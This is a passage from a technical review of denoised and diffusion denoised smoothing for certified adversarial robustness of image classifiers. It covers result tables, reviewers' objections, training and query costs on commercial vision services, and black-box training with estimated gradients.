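| Retrained on noise | 62% (70) | 52% (70) | 45% (62) | 39% (62) | 34% (62) | 29% (50) |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| No denoiser | 7% (10) | 3% (9) | 0% (9) | 0% (16) | 0% (16) | 0% (16) |
| Denoiser, black-box | 45% (81) | 20% (68) | 15% (21) | 13% (21) | 11% (16) | 10% (16) |
| Denoiser, white-box | 56% (72) | 41% (62) | 28% (62) | 19% (44) | 16% (42) | 13% (44) |
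| Retrained on noise | 59% (77) | 45% (77) | 31% (65) | 21% (65) | 18% (45) | 13% (45) |

At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 31% with black-box access and 33% with white-box access. The improvement at radius 0.25 was smaller because a ResNet-50 classifies weakly noisy images fairly well without the denoiser, and its certified accuracy was already 32%.

### Why the ImageNet gap widens

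On CIFAR-10, the white-box pipeline's certified accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the retrained classifier's at every radius. On ImageNet it was 12 points behind at radius 0.25, 19 at 0.5 and 25 at 1.0. The gap stopped growing at larger radii only because the retrained classifier was certifying fewer images too. The pipeline certified four-fifths as many images as the retrained classifier at radius 0.25, but only about a fifth as many at 1.5.

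The clean accuracies point to the cause. With 10,000 copies, a radius of 0.5 requires a noise level of at least 0.16 and a radius of 1.0 at least 0.31, so the systems in the right-hand columns needed stronger noise. Between those two radii, the retrained classifier's clean accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, and the white-box pipeline's fell from 60% to 38%. The pipeline therefore failed to recognise many photographs under strong noise, regardless of how stable its labels were.

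A network trained on noisy photographs can learn to rely on features that survive the noise, such as large shapes. The frozen ResNet-50 still relies on the features it learned from sharp photographs, so the denoiser has to restore them. DnCNN is poorly suited to doing this on large images. In its standard form, with 17 layers of 3 × 3 filters, each output pixel depends on a window of 35 × 35 input pixels. That window can cover a whole CIFAR-10 image but only about 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph, so DnCNN has to reconstruct details such as an elephant's ear without information from the rest of the animal.

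The training also differed, because stability training from scratch required too much computation on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues did not separate the effect of training from that of image size, so their experiments don't show how much of the ImageNet gap more training would have closed.

### CIFAR-10 figures near the level of chance

Some of the low figures for CIFAR-10 are less meaningful than they seem. A pipeline that gave every image the same label would be right for 10% of the test set and would always receive the largest possible radius. With enough noise, its certified accuracy would therefore be 10% in every column of the table.

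The black-box pipeline did no better than this at the largest radii, where it certified 11% and 10%. At radii of 0.75 and 1.0 it did only a little better, and its clean accuracy had dropped to 21%. These results are weak evidence that the denoiser helped a black-box classifier at radii above 0.5. Without a denoiser, the network certified 7% at radius 0.25, but it may have been giving most noisy images the same label, since its clean accuracy was 10%. If so, the rise from 7% to 45% understates the denoiser's contribution. This problem hardly arises on ImageNet, where giving every image the same label is right for one photograph in a thousand.

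### Which training transfers to an unseen classifier

The best way to train the denoiser depended on access to the classifier. With white-box access on CIFAR-10, stability training from scratch gave higher certified accuracy than the MSE objective or the combined scheme. On ImageNet, the combined scheme did better than MSE alone.

When the classifier was unseen, stability training from scratch depended on having many surrogates, while the combined scheme worked about as well with one as with 14. MSE training alone is simplest for a customer with no comparable classifier to train against, though it certifies fewer images.

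Black-box access reduced certified accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The loss on ImageNet was between one and four points. On CIFAR-10 it was 11 points at radius 0.25 and 21 points at radius 0.5, where certified accuracy fell by half. This is probably partly because the white-box pipeline on CIFAR-10 could use stability training from scratch, the scheme that transfers worst. On ImageNet, both pipelines used the same two schemes, and the surrogates were closely related to the classifier under test.

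### Four commercial image services

Salman and colleagues also put their denoisers in front of four public services, without access to the underlying models: Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS and Clarifai. They used denoisers trained with MSE and with the combined scheme, with noise at σ = 0.25. In *Certify online Vision API*, Hadi Salman (2020) described the test set as 100 photographs drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set.

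The code that Microsoft released made 20 noisy copies of each photograph, cleaned them, sent them to the service and took the most frequent answer as its guess. It then sent 100 fresh copies and counted how many received that label. The services return a list of descriptions with scores, and the code used only the first description. If a service returned nothing, the code recorded "None" and treated it as a label like any other. The code also clipped the noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and saved each cleaned copy as an image file before sending it. Neither step affects the proof, because both come after the noise and so form part of the base classifier.

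All four services yielded certified predictions in this way, but the certified radii were small. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.38. An attacker would exceed that on a 224 × 224 colour image by changing about 10,000 of its 150,528 pixel values by one step on the 255-step scale. If 90 of the 100 copies receive the same label, the radius falls to 0.19, whereas the same share of 10,000 copies would certify 0.31. At least 66 of the 100 must agree before the program can certify anything, compared with about 51.6% of 10,000.

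"Correct" also had a different meaning in this test. Microsoft's program first sent the clean photograph to the service and took the answer as the true label. A service that labelled an elephant "outdoor" would therefore be counted as correct if it gave the cleaned copies the same label. This is sensible for a customer who wants the service's usual answer to be stable, and the services' descriptions do not match ImageNet's 1,000 classes anyway. But the results measure agreement with the service's own answer, so they are not comparable with the certified accuracies in the table. They also do not rank the four services fairly, since a service that favours broad descriptions has an easier task than one that names the species.

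A customer can obtain valid certificates for a service without seeing inside it, but 100 copies per photograph are enough to certify only a small radius, and 100 photographs are too few to estimate precisely how often the method succeeds. The test therefore supports a narrower claim than the abstract of the conference version, in which Salman and colleagues wrote that providers and users could "seamlessly convert" existing services into provably robust ones.

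### How fair the comparison is

Salman and colleagues certified each image using 10,000 noisy copies, whereas Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000. For most images this makes little difference. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, about 98.2% of 10,000 copies must receive the same label, compared with 97.9% of 100,000. Near the maximum certifiable radius, the smaller sample makes certification much harder. For a radius of 0.75 at the same noise level, at most 3 of 10,000 copies can receive a different label, compared with about 100 of 100,000.

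This probably lowered some of the denoiser's ImageNet results. The white-box pipeline has the same clean accuracy, 60%, at radii 0.5 and 0.75, which suggests that both figures come from σ = 0.25. For the larger radius, the retrained classifier could use stronger noise, which left that radius further from the cap. With 100,000 copies, the denoiser's 20% at radius 0.75 would probably have been higher, but the sample size cannot explain a gap of 25 points.

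The choice of settings favoured the denoiser. Each entry in the table comes from whichever settings did best at that radius, so no single system achieves a whole row. The white-box row for ImageNet combines at least three systems, with clean accuracies of 67%, 60% and 38%. The system that reaches 14% at radius 1.0 has a clean accuracy of only 38%, so it cannot also reach the 50% listed at radius 0.25. Cohen and colleagues had also reported results from the best noise level for each radius, but adding a denoiser gives more settings to choose from, including the training objective and the surrogates. Picking the best of many similar results on the same test images tends to slightly overstate how good the best one is.

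The retrained classifier in the comparison was also stronger than the original. Salman and colleagues list its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 as 52%, while Cohen and colleagues had reported 49%. Taking fewer noisy copies cannot have raised the figure. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 70% compared with 67%, so the most likely explanation is a somewhat better network. The software that Salman and colleagues released includes a script for training classifiers on noisy images, which suggests that they trained their own. Compared with the 2019 figure, the white-box pipeline would fall short by 16 points at radius 0.5 rather than 19. On CIFAR-10, the two sets of results for retrained classifiers differ by at most two points in either direction.

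### The reviewers' objections

One of the three reviewers who assessed the paper by Salman and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asked whether the improvements were statistically significant. The main ones clearly are. With 500 images, the number used in the released CIFAR-10 example, a result of 33% has a standard error of about two percentage points, while the denoiser's gain over the bare classifier on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 29 points. The difference between 31% and 33% for the two kinds of access would be only ten images, too few to show that white-box access helped at that radius.

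Another reviewer noticed that the gap between denoised smoothing and the retrained classifier was wider with the ResNet-50 than with the ResNet-18, and worried that the method might not scale. The concern was reasonable, because a larger network gains more from retraining, having more capacity to adapt to the noise, while a larger frozen network still receives the same imperfect images from the denoiser. If those images are the main constraint on performance, a better classifier will bring only limited gains.

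The same reviewer objected that training surrogate classifiers contradicted the claim to avoid retraining. This objection has some merit for CIFAR-10, where Salman and colleagues trained 14 surrogates, but less for ImageNet, where anyone can download a suitable network. A third complaint was that a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise might fail on other kinds. Salman and colleagues replied that they would train a denoiser for each kind, which the reviewer considered a practical limitation. The system adds the noise itself, so an attacker cannot change which kind it uses, but a user who wants guarantees for several norms would still need several denoisers.

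The metareviewer recommended that NeurIPS accept the paper by Salman and colleagues, saying that it was simple, could lead to later work, and offered the first provable defence that did not require retraining. In a February 2021 blog post, Salman and colleagues called their work "only a starting point". Their method had not matched noise-augmented training on ImageNet, and they said the next step was to strengthen the guarantees, particularly for classifiers that the defender cannot inspect.

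## What the extra model costs to train, run and maintain

Denoised smoothing does not change the classifier's weights, but someone must still train the denoiser, run it on every noisy copy, and replace it when the images or the noise level change. For one ImageNet classifier, training the denoiser took about as much computing as retraining the classifier on noisy images. The method takes clearly less computing than retraining when several classifiers share a denoiser. Customers of commercial services cannot retrain the classifier, and they pay mostly for queries.

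### Training

Salman and colleagues reported their average time to train a denoiser for one noise level, using one Nvidia P100 graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four faster V100 cards for ImageNet. The wide DnCNN has 128 filters per layer instead of 64.

| Dataset, denoiser and classifier | MSE objective | Stability fine-tuning after MSE | Stability objective from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DnCNN, ResNet-110 | 0.8 hours | 0.3 hours | 9.8 hours |
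| CIFAR-10, MemNet, ResNet-110 | 2.1 hours | 0.7 hours | 20.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, wide DnCNN, ResNet-110 | 3.1 hours | 0.8 hours | 26.0 hours |
| ImageNet, DnCNN, ResNet-18 | 8.8 hours | 36.1 hours | not tried |
| ImageNet, DnCNN, ResNet-34 | 8.8 hours | 38.3 hours | not tried |
| ImageNet, DnCNN, ResNet-50 | 8.8 hours | 42.3 hours | not tried |

For the ResNet-50, the two stages of the combined scheme take a total of 51 hours on four GPUs, or about 204 GPU-hours. Three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) require three denoisers and about 613 GPU-hours. Retraining the classifier took Cohen and colleagues three days on four GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours per noise level, on different hardware. A provider with white-box access therefore saves little computing by training a denoiser instead of retraining the classifier, and the resulting pipeline certifies fewer photographs. Training a denoiser only on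 the MSE objective takes much less computing, at 35 GPU-hours per noise level, but the denoiser is less effective.

The computing time costs little. Clarifai rents out an Nvidia B200, a far newer card than the V100, for $5.99 an hour. Even if the B200 were no faster than the V100, 204 hours would cost about $1,220.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet takes so long mainly because it makes 20 passes through the training images, while the MSE stage makes five. Attaching the ResNet-50 lengthens each pass by only about a fifth. Stability training from scratch would have taken 53 days on the same four cards if it had used the 600 passes that Salman and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Fewer passes would probably have been enough, because ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but these experiments don't show how many.

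The times in the table are for single training runs, and finding good settings takes many runs. For stability training from scratch on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues list six learning-rate schedules. Trying all six on all three denoisers would take about 340 hours for one noise level. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned with a single setting and used only DnCNN, because of limits on GPU memory. The ImageNet figures are therefore closer to the experiment's total training time, but a wider search might have found a better denoiser.

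Salman and colleagues released their trained denoisers as a free download. Users who work with ordinary photographs and can accept one of the noise levels the team chose don't need to train their own.

### What has to be redone after a change

A denoiser trained only on the MSE objective depends on the images and the noise level. One trained for stability also depends on a particular classifier. The table shows how changing any of these affects each kind of denoiser, using the ImageNet times for a ResNet-50.

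| Change | MSE denoiser | Denoiser with stability fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the classifier | Keep it | Keep it at some loss, or repeat the fine-tuning (169 GPU-hours per noise level) |
| Another classifier for the same kind of image | Share it | Share it at some loss, or fine-tune another copy (169 GPU-hours per noise level) |
| New noise level | Train another (35 GPU-hours) | Train another (204 GPU-hours) |
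| New kind of image, such as X-rays | Retrain for every noise level | Retrain for every noise level |

Keeping an old fine-tuned denoiser with a new classifier may reduce certified accuracy only slightly, since denoisers trained with surrogate classifiers did almost as well on ImageNet as those trained with the classifier itself. A new version of a classifier usually resembles the old one at least as closely as a ResNet-50 resembles a ResNet-18, so the old denoiser should transfer about as well as the surrogate-trained ones did. Keeping it is riskier if the new classifier has a very different design, and the MSE denoiser is safer in that case. The operator has to measure certified accuracy again after either change.

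Sharing denoisers matters most to a provider with many classifiers. Suppose a provider has ten classifiers for ordinary photographs and wants three noise levels. Retraining each classifier for each noise level would take about 8,600 GPU-hours at the 2019 speed, and fine-tuning a denoiser for every combination would take about 5,200. Three MSE denoisers shared by all ten classifiers would take 105 GPU-hours, and three denoisers fine-tuned with one of the ten as a surrogate would take about 613. The surrogate option looks best on these numbers, though the ImageNet evidence for it comes from three closely related networks.

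One reason Salman and colleagues gave for the method is that a provider may want to sell a robust version of its service without having to maintain and continually retrain two models that it must evaluate and validate separately. They are right about retraining. If the provider adds a new category to its list of labels, a noise-trained classifier must learn it from labelled noisy photographs, while an MSE denoiser can stay as it is.

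The argument is weaker for validation. The pipeline is less accurate on clean images than the classifier alone and makes different mistakes, so the provider has to test it separately. Most customers would also prefer the more accurate classifier, so the provider would still offer both. For a provider with one classifier that rarely changes, retraining a second copy on noisy images looks like the better choice.

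### Running the pipeline

Every vote requires one pass through the denoiser and one through the classifier. DnCNN has about 0.56 million weights in its standard form, compared with about 26 million in a ResNet-50, but it can still be slow because it never shrinks the image and so applies nearly all its weights at every pixel. A 224 × 224 photograph takes about 28 billion multiplications, roughly seven times as many as the ResNet-50 needs.

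One training pass through ImageNet took 6,320 seconds with the denoiser alone and 7,620 seconds with the ResNet-50 attached, so the denoiser accounted for most of the time. If it also makes each vote take six to eight times as long, the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed to certify a photograph with 100,000 copies would become 11 to 15 minutes on the same card. With 10,000 copies, it would take a little over a minute. The denoiser adds proportionally less time on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-110 took about as long as DnCNN.

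Few users need a certificate for every image. The software that Salman and colleagues released has separate commands for predicting a label and certifying it. A provider can certify a few hundred test images once to learn how robust the pipeline is, then answer everyday requests with about 100 copies of each image, which would take about a second per photograph on the 2019 card. Each of those photographs still has a true robust radius, but the user doesn't learn how large it is. Someone who needs a proven radius for a particular photograph, for example in a dispute over an attacked image, has to run thousands of votes. The ready-made diffusion models that later replaced custom denoisers require even more computation per vote.

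### Paying for queries

A customer of a commercial service runs the denoiser on their own machine and pays the provider to classify each cleaned copy. For each denoiser, Salman and colleagues sent 100 copies of each of 100 photographs to four services, which makes 40,000 queries. Each photograph also needed 20 copies for the initial guess and one query for the clean original, which adds about a fifth. They tested four denoisers at each of two noise levels, so the total was at least 320,000 queries, not counting those extras. They wrote that they stopped at 100 copies per photograph because of their budget.

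That test is now cheap to run. Google Cloud labels 1,000 images a month for free and charges $1.50 per 1,000 after that, falling to $1.00 above five million (*Cloud Vision pricing*). AWS charges $1.00 per 1,000 images at first, falling in steps to $0.25 (*Amazon Rekognition pricing*). An older Clarifai price list, *Self-service usage pricing plans*, puts ordinary image classification at $1.20 per 1,000 requests. The table shows what the votes for one denoiser cost if the customer doesn't use the service for anything else that month.

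| Service | 100 photographs, 100 copies each | 100 photographs, 10,000 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $13.50 | $1,498.50 |
| AWS | $10 | $1,000 |
| Clarifai | $12 | $1,200 |

Microsoft also bills each image-tagging call as a separate transaction, according to its *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools*. If its rate is similar, repeating the 2020 test with one denoiser would cost a little under $50 for all four services. Certifying a photograph with 10,000 copies, as Salman and colleagues did in their own ImageNet experiments, would cost $10 to $15. At Google's rate, certifying about 80 photographs would cost as much as the 204 GPU-hours of training.

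They did run one larger test, on Azure, with 1,000 copies of each of the 100 photographs. Certified accuracy rose, as the theory predicts.

Everyday prediction is expensive too. A customer who labels 10,000 photographs a month with Google pays $13.50. Labeling 100 noisy copies of each photograph raises the bill to about $1,500, and the customer still gets only labels, without certified radii. A provider who runs the pipeline in-house pays only for the computing, so the method is much easier to justify when providers offer it than when customers add it themselves.

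Customers also can't control how long a service lasts. Microsoft will retire Azure's image analysis service on September 25, 2028, and asked customers to plan their move by September 2026. It scheduled support for older versions of the interface, 1.0 to 3.1, to end on September 13, 2026. A customer who moves to another service can keep using an MSE denoiser, but has to pay again to measure how well it works with the new one.

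### Images and gradients

Training with the MSE objective requires only clean images like those the classifier will process, but these can be scarce. A hospital that wants to protect an X-ray classifier it bought may have far fewer images than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet contains, and a denoiser trained on everyday photographs would probably blur the details that matter in an X-ray.

Training with the stability objective also requires the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of the cleaned image. This gradient shows which changes to the denoiser's output would make the classifier more confident of the right label. With only black-box access to the classifier, the gradient has to come from a surrogate classifier.

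In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) objected that choosing a surrogate requires knowing what type of model the real classifier is and what it does. Someone without medical expertise may not know which model is a fair substitute for a medical system. A surrogate can also be built by querying the classifier and imitating its outputs, but they noted that this takes a great many queries even for handwritten digits. They proposed estimating the missing gradient from the real classifier's outputs instead.

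### Training from the classifier's answers alone

Methods that estimate gradients from a function's outputs are called zeroth-order methods. Let L(z) be the stability loss when the classifier receives the cleaned image z. To estimate the slope of L for one pixel value, the defender raises that value slightly and queries the classifier again:

slope for value i ≈ (L(z + μeᵢ) − L(z)) / μ

Here eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 elsewhere, and μ is a small step, 0.005 in these experiments. If that step raises the loss from 0.690 to 0.691, the slope is 0.2. The defender owns the denoiser, so ordinary backpropagation can use the estimated slopes to compute gradients for its weights.

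Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time takes 3,072 extra queries per CIFAR-10 image at each training step. Another method uses fewer queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction and averaging the results over q such directions. The variance of this estimate grows in proportion to d/q, where d is the number of values. With 192 random directions for 3,072 values, Zhang and colleagues got gradients so noisy that the finished pipeline certified only 5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5.

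They solved this by reducing d with an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image to 192 numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training then goes as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on clean images until it reconstructs them well.
2. Freeze the decoder, attach it to the front of the classifier, and treat the two as one black box that takes 192 numbers.
3. Pass a noisy image through the denoiser and the encoder, and query the black box with the resulting numbers.
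4. Query it 192 more times, changing one number each time, and compute the 192 slopes.
5. Backpropagate the slopes through the encoder and the denoiser, and update both.

The certificate remains valid because the encoder and decoder, like the denoiser, process the image only after the noise is added. Each query must return the classifier's probabilities, not just a label, because the loss depends on them. Zhang and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110.

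| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradients, no autoencoder, 192 random directions | 44.8% | 19.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Autoencoder, 20 random directions | 42.7% | 29.6% | 17.9% | 8.5% |
| Autoencoder, 192 random directions | 63.1% | 45.7% | 27.8% | 10.9% |
| Autoencoder, each of the 192 numbers in turn | 72.2% | 54.9% | 35.5% | 16.4% |
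| Autoencoder, true gradients | 76.0% | 59.1% | 38.5% | 18.2% |
| Denoised smoothing, true gradients | 71.8% | 51.7% | 30.2% | 11.9% |
| Classifier retrained on noise | 76.4% | 60.6% | 41.2% | 21.1% |

Estimating the gradient rather than knowing it lowers certified accuracy by only three percentage points at radius 0.5. The accuracy with estimated gradients is also well above the 20% that Salman and colleagues reported for black-box access with surrogates. The apparent advantage over white-box denoised smoothing is less convincing, because Zhang and colleagues measured 30.2% for that method at radius 0.5, whereas Salman and colleagues had reported 41% with their best settings.

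Starting from an MSE denoiser saves a lot of time with white-box access, but when the gradients had to be estimated, it reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 35.5% to 26.3%. Zhang and colleagues think the pretrained denoiser gets stuck in a poor solution that it cannot escape using the estimated gradients.

Larger images are harder for the method. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress each photograph from 150,528 values to 1,152. Their pipeline, which uses estimated gradients, certified 43% of test photographs at radius 0.5, compared with 69% for white-box denoised smoothing. The same autoencoder with true gradients certified 54%, so the compression accounts for about 15 of the 26 points lost and the estimated gradients for the rest. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try the full dataset.

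The number of queries is the main obstacle. Training one CIFAR-10 denoiser takes about 5.8 billion queries, because each of 600 passes covers 50,000 images and makes 192 queries per image. At current rates for a month's use, these would cost about $1.5 million at AWS and $5.8 million at Google. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on their own machine, where each pass took 29 minutes instead of one minute, so training took about 12 days. The method is therefore far too expensive for a customer who pays per image, but it suits a defender whose supplier keeps the model secret while allowing unlimited queries, perhaps by installing a sealed copy on the defender's hardware.

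A better denoiser can reduce the number of queries. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) replaced DnCNN with a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, passing fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. It also added two loss terms that pull the classifier's responses to denoised images towards its responses to the noise-free originals. With 192 random directions and no autoencoder, this method certified 38% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 5% for DnCNN. The version with an autoencoder certified 43%, but only 36% when trained without the two extra loss terms, so the U-Net accounts for only part of the improvement.

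With 20 random directions and no autoencoder, Verma and colleagues still certified 36% at radius 0.5. At radius 0.75, the version with an autoencoder certified 30% with 20 queries but 23% with 192, which is hard to explain because more queries should give better gradients. Differences of several points between their runs may therefore mean little. Even at 20 queries per image, 600 passes through CIFAR-10 require about 600 million queries, which would cost more than $160,000 at AWS.

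## 2021 to 2023: ready-made diffusion models replace the custom denoiser

Diffusion models, which are used in many AI image generators, learn to generate pictures by learning to remove Gaussian noise, which is also the denoiser's job in denoised smoothing. In 2022 researchers put a published diffusion model in front of a published classifier and, without further training, certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, up from 33% with the custom denoisers of 2020. Better denoising accounts for somewhat less than half of that gain, and a better classifier for the rest. The new denoiser also made each vote much slower.

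### One network for every noise level

To train a diffusion model, a developer takes a clean image x, picks a step t at random from a fixed schedule, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

α_t falls from nearly 1 at the start of the schedule to nearly 0 at the end, so x_t ranges from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The network estimates ε from x_t and t, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021) mostly used a schedule of 4,000 steps. To generate an image, a user starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, working back through the schedule.

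Denoised smoothing needs only what the network learned in training. Subtracting the estimated noise from x_t and dividing by √α_t gives an estimate of the image x. At a given step t, the squared errors of the noise and image estimates differ only by a constant factor. A diffusion model is therefore a denoiser trained at thousands of noise levels at once, with an objective very close to MSE. It takes t as an extra input that specifies the noise level.

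Lee (2021), in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, tried a close relative of these models. The score function is the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density, and at a noisy image it points towards more probable images. A result from the 1950s links it to denoising. If p_σ is the density of images with noise of standard deviation σ, the denoiser with the smallest expected squared error is

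D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

A network that has learned the score at many noise levels can therefore denoise at all of them. Lee trained one such network for each dataset, using 20 noise levels between 0.05 and 1.0. As Salman and colleagues had done with their denoisers, Lee put the network in front of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, this method certified 41% of images at radius 0.5 and 24% at radius 1.0, compared with 33% and 14% for the white-box denoisers of 2020. On CIFAR-10, it did about as well as those denoisers up to radius 1.0 and worse beyond that.

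Lee's training did not involve the classifier, so someone with only black-box access to it could get the same ImageNet results. Lee also tested the extension to the ℓ1 norm, which Salman and colleagues had only described. These tests used the same network for uniform noise and for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Because the formula above holds only for Gaussian noise, Lee had to remove these other types of noise in several steps.

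### Diffusion denoised smoothing

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, downloaded pretrained networks instead of training their own as Lee had. They named the method diffusion denoised smoothing and wrote that it "requires no new technical ideas". They only had to work out how to convert the noisy images used in randomized smoothing into the kind a diffusion model takes as input.

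Randomized smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ to an image at full strength. A diffusion model takes an image that has been shrunk by a factor of √α_t, with noise of standard deviation √(1 − α_t). Multiplying the smoothing copy by √α_t shrinks the image by the right factor and leaves noise of standard deviation σ√α_t. The two agree when

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1/(1 + σ²)

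For σ = 0.5, α_t is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The rescaled noise then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √0.8 = 0.447, which equals √0.2, as the model requires.

This calculation uses the diffusion model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1 and is twice as wide as the usual scale from 0 to 1. Noise levels and certified radii are therefore halved when converted to the usual scale, so a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.25. The next table gives the conversion for the three standard noise levels. Its last column applies to the 4,000-step schedule that Nichol and Dhariwal proposed for small images.

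| σ, pixels from 0 to 1 | σ, pixels from −1 to 1 | α_t | Step t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 1,160 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | about 1,980 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | about 2,810 |

A single vote then goes as follows:

1. Put the pixels on the scale from −1 to 1 and add the noise.
2. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once, at step t, and compute the clean image from its noise estimate.
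4. Classify the result.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.4 on the model's scale and α_t = 0.8. Noise of +0.3 raises the value to 0.7, and rescaling makes it 0.626. The added noise is 0.6 standard deviations. If the model estimates 0.5, the cleaned value is (0.626 − 0.447 × 0.5)/0.894 = 0.45, which removes most of the noise.

Step 3 is called one-shot denoising because it stops after the model's first estimate. The proof for f∘D covers all four steps. The same network is used for every row of the table, whereas Salman and colleagues had to train a denoiser for each noise level. A user with black-box access also no longer needs surrogate classifiers or estimated gradients.

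### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million weights from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021). It is about a thousand times the size of the 2020 DnCNN denoiser. They chose a version that does not take the image's class as input. The classifier was BEiT large, a vision transformer with 305 million weights that labels 88.6% of clean test photographs correctly. They ran the certification on 1,000 photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

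| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser, white-box (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Lee's score network (2021) | 41% | 24% | 11% | – | – |
| Best of nine other methods | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Nearly all of the nine other methods train a classifier specially to withstand noise, and the row shows the best result among them at each radius. As in 2020, the entries for diffusion denoised smoothing come from different noise levels. The 71.1% is for σ = 0.25 (82.8% clean accuracy), the results at radii 1.0 and 1.5 are for σ = 0.5 (77.1%), and those at 2.0 and 3.0 are for σ = 1.0 (60.0%).

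In their abstract, Carlini and colleagues report a gain at radius 0.5 of 14 percentage points over any earlier certified method and 30 points over denoised smoothing. The 14-point gain is consistent with the 57% in the table, and the 30-point gain with Lee's 41%. Compared with the 33% of Salman and colleagues, the gain is 38 points. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that their method beats every earlier defence up to radius 2 and trails by seven points at radius 3, but their own results are slightly below the best earlier ones at radii 1.5 and 2.0 and ten points below at 3.0. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the results at radii 1.5 and 2.0 are best read as ties.

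### How much the classifier contributed

Most of the earlier methods used a ResNet-50, which is far less accurate than BEiT even on clean photographs. Carlini and colleagues did not test a weaker classifier on ImageNet, so their experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the better denoiser and how much from the better classifier. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran the method with a ResNet-50 and also fine-tuned a BEiT on noisy photographs, without any denoiser. Every system in the table below used 10,000 noisy copies per photograph.

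| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on noise | 66.4% | 48.6% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-50 with diffusion denoiser | 67.4% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% | 8.0% |
| BEiT, trained on noise | 82.0% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| BEiT with diffusion denoiser | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

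With a ResNet-50, replacing the custom denoiser with the diffusion model raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 33% to 49%. Replacing the ResNet-50 with BEiT then raises it to 71%. The classifier accounts for even more of the 14-point lead over all earlier methods, since a BEiT trained on noise in the simplest way reaches 70%. The two BEiT rows are not perfectly comparable, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained theirs on 224 × 224 pixel images instead of 512 × 512 and certified 500 photographs instead of 1,000. Neither difference seems likely to affect the comparison much.

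The table also shows how much the denoiser had improved. On ImageNet, the custom denoiser was 19 points behind noise-augmented training at radius 0.5 and 25 points behind at 1.0. With the diffusion model, a frozen ResNet-50 matches noise-augmented training at 0.5 and is four points behind at 1.0. At small and moderate radii, leaving a good classifier unchanged therefore loses little or no certified accuracy.

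A denoiser that works with any classifier also makes it easy to switch to a better one. Lee had found on CIFAR-10 that, of four classifiers behind the same denoiser, the more accurate ones certified more images. Carlini and colleagues could use BEiT as soon as it was published, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a version of it on noisy images, which took 30 passes through the ImageNet training set for each noise level.

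At large radii, the denoiser still does worse than training the classifier on noise. Some of the drop at radius 3.0 comes from the number of samples, because with σ = 1.0 at least 9,997 of the 10,000 copies must receive the same label. But the noise-trained BEiT had to meet the same requirement and certified four points more. Carlini and colleagues suggest that diffusion models "hallucinate" content when an image is extremely noisy, and strengthen the signal of a wrong class. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) calls the resulting errors over-confidence, and gives the example of a denoiser that fills in an object to suit the background.

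### CIFAR-10, extra data and fine-tuning

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a diffusion model with 50 million weights and two classifiers. The first, a vision transformer (ViT) with 87 million weights, was pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs and reached 97.9% accuracy on clean images. The second, a Wide-ResNet with 36 million weights, was trained only on CIFAR-10 and reached 95.2%. Carlini and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images, using 100,000 copies of each. They also fine-tuned both classifiers on training images that they had noised and then denoised.

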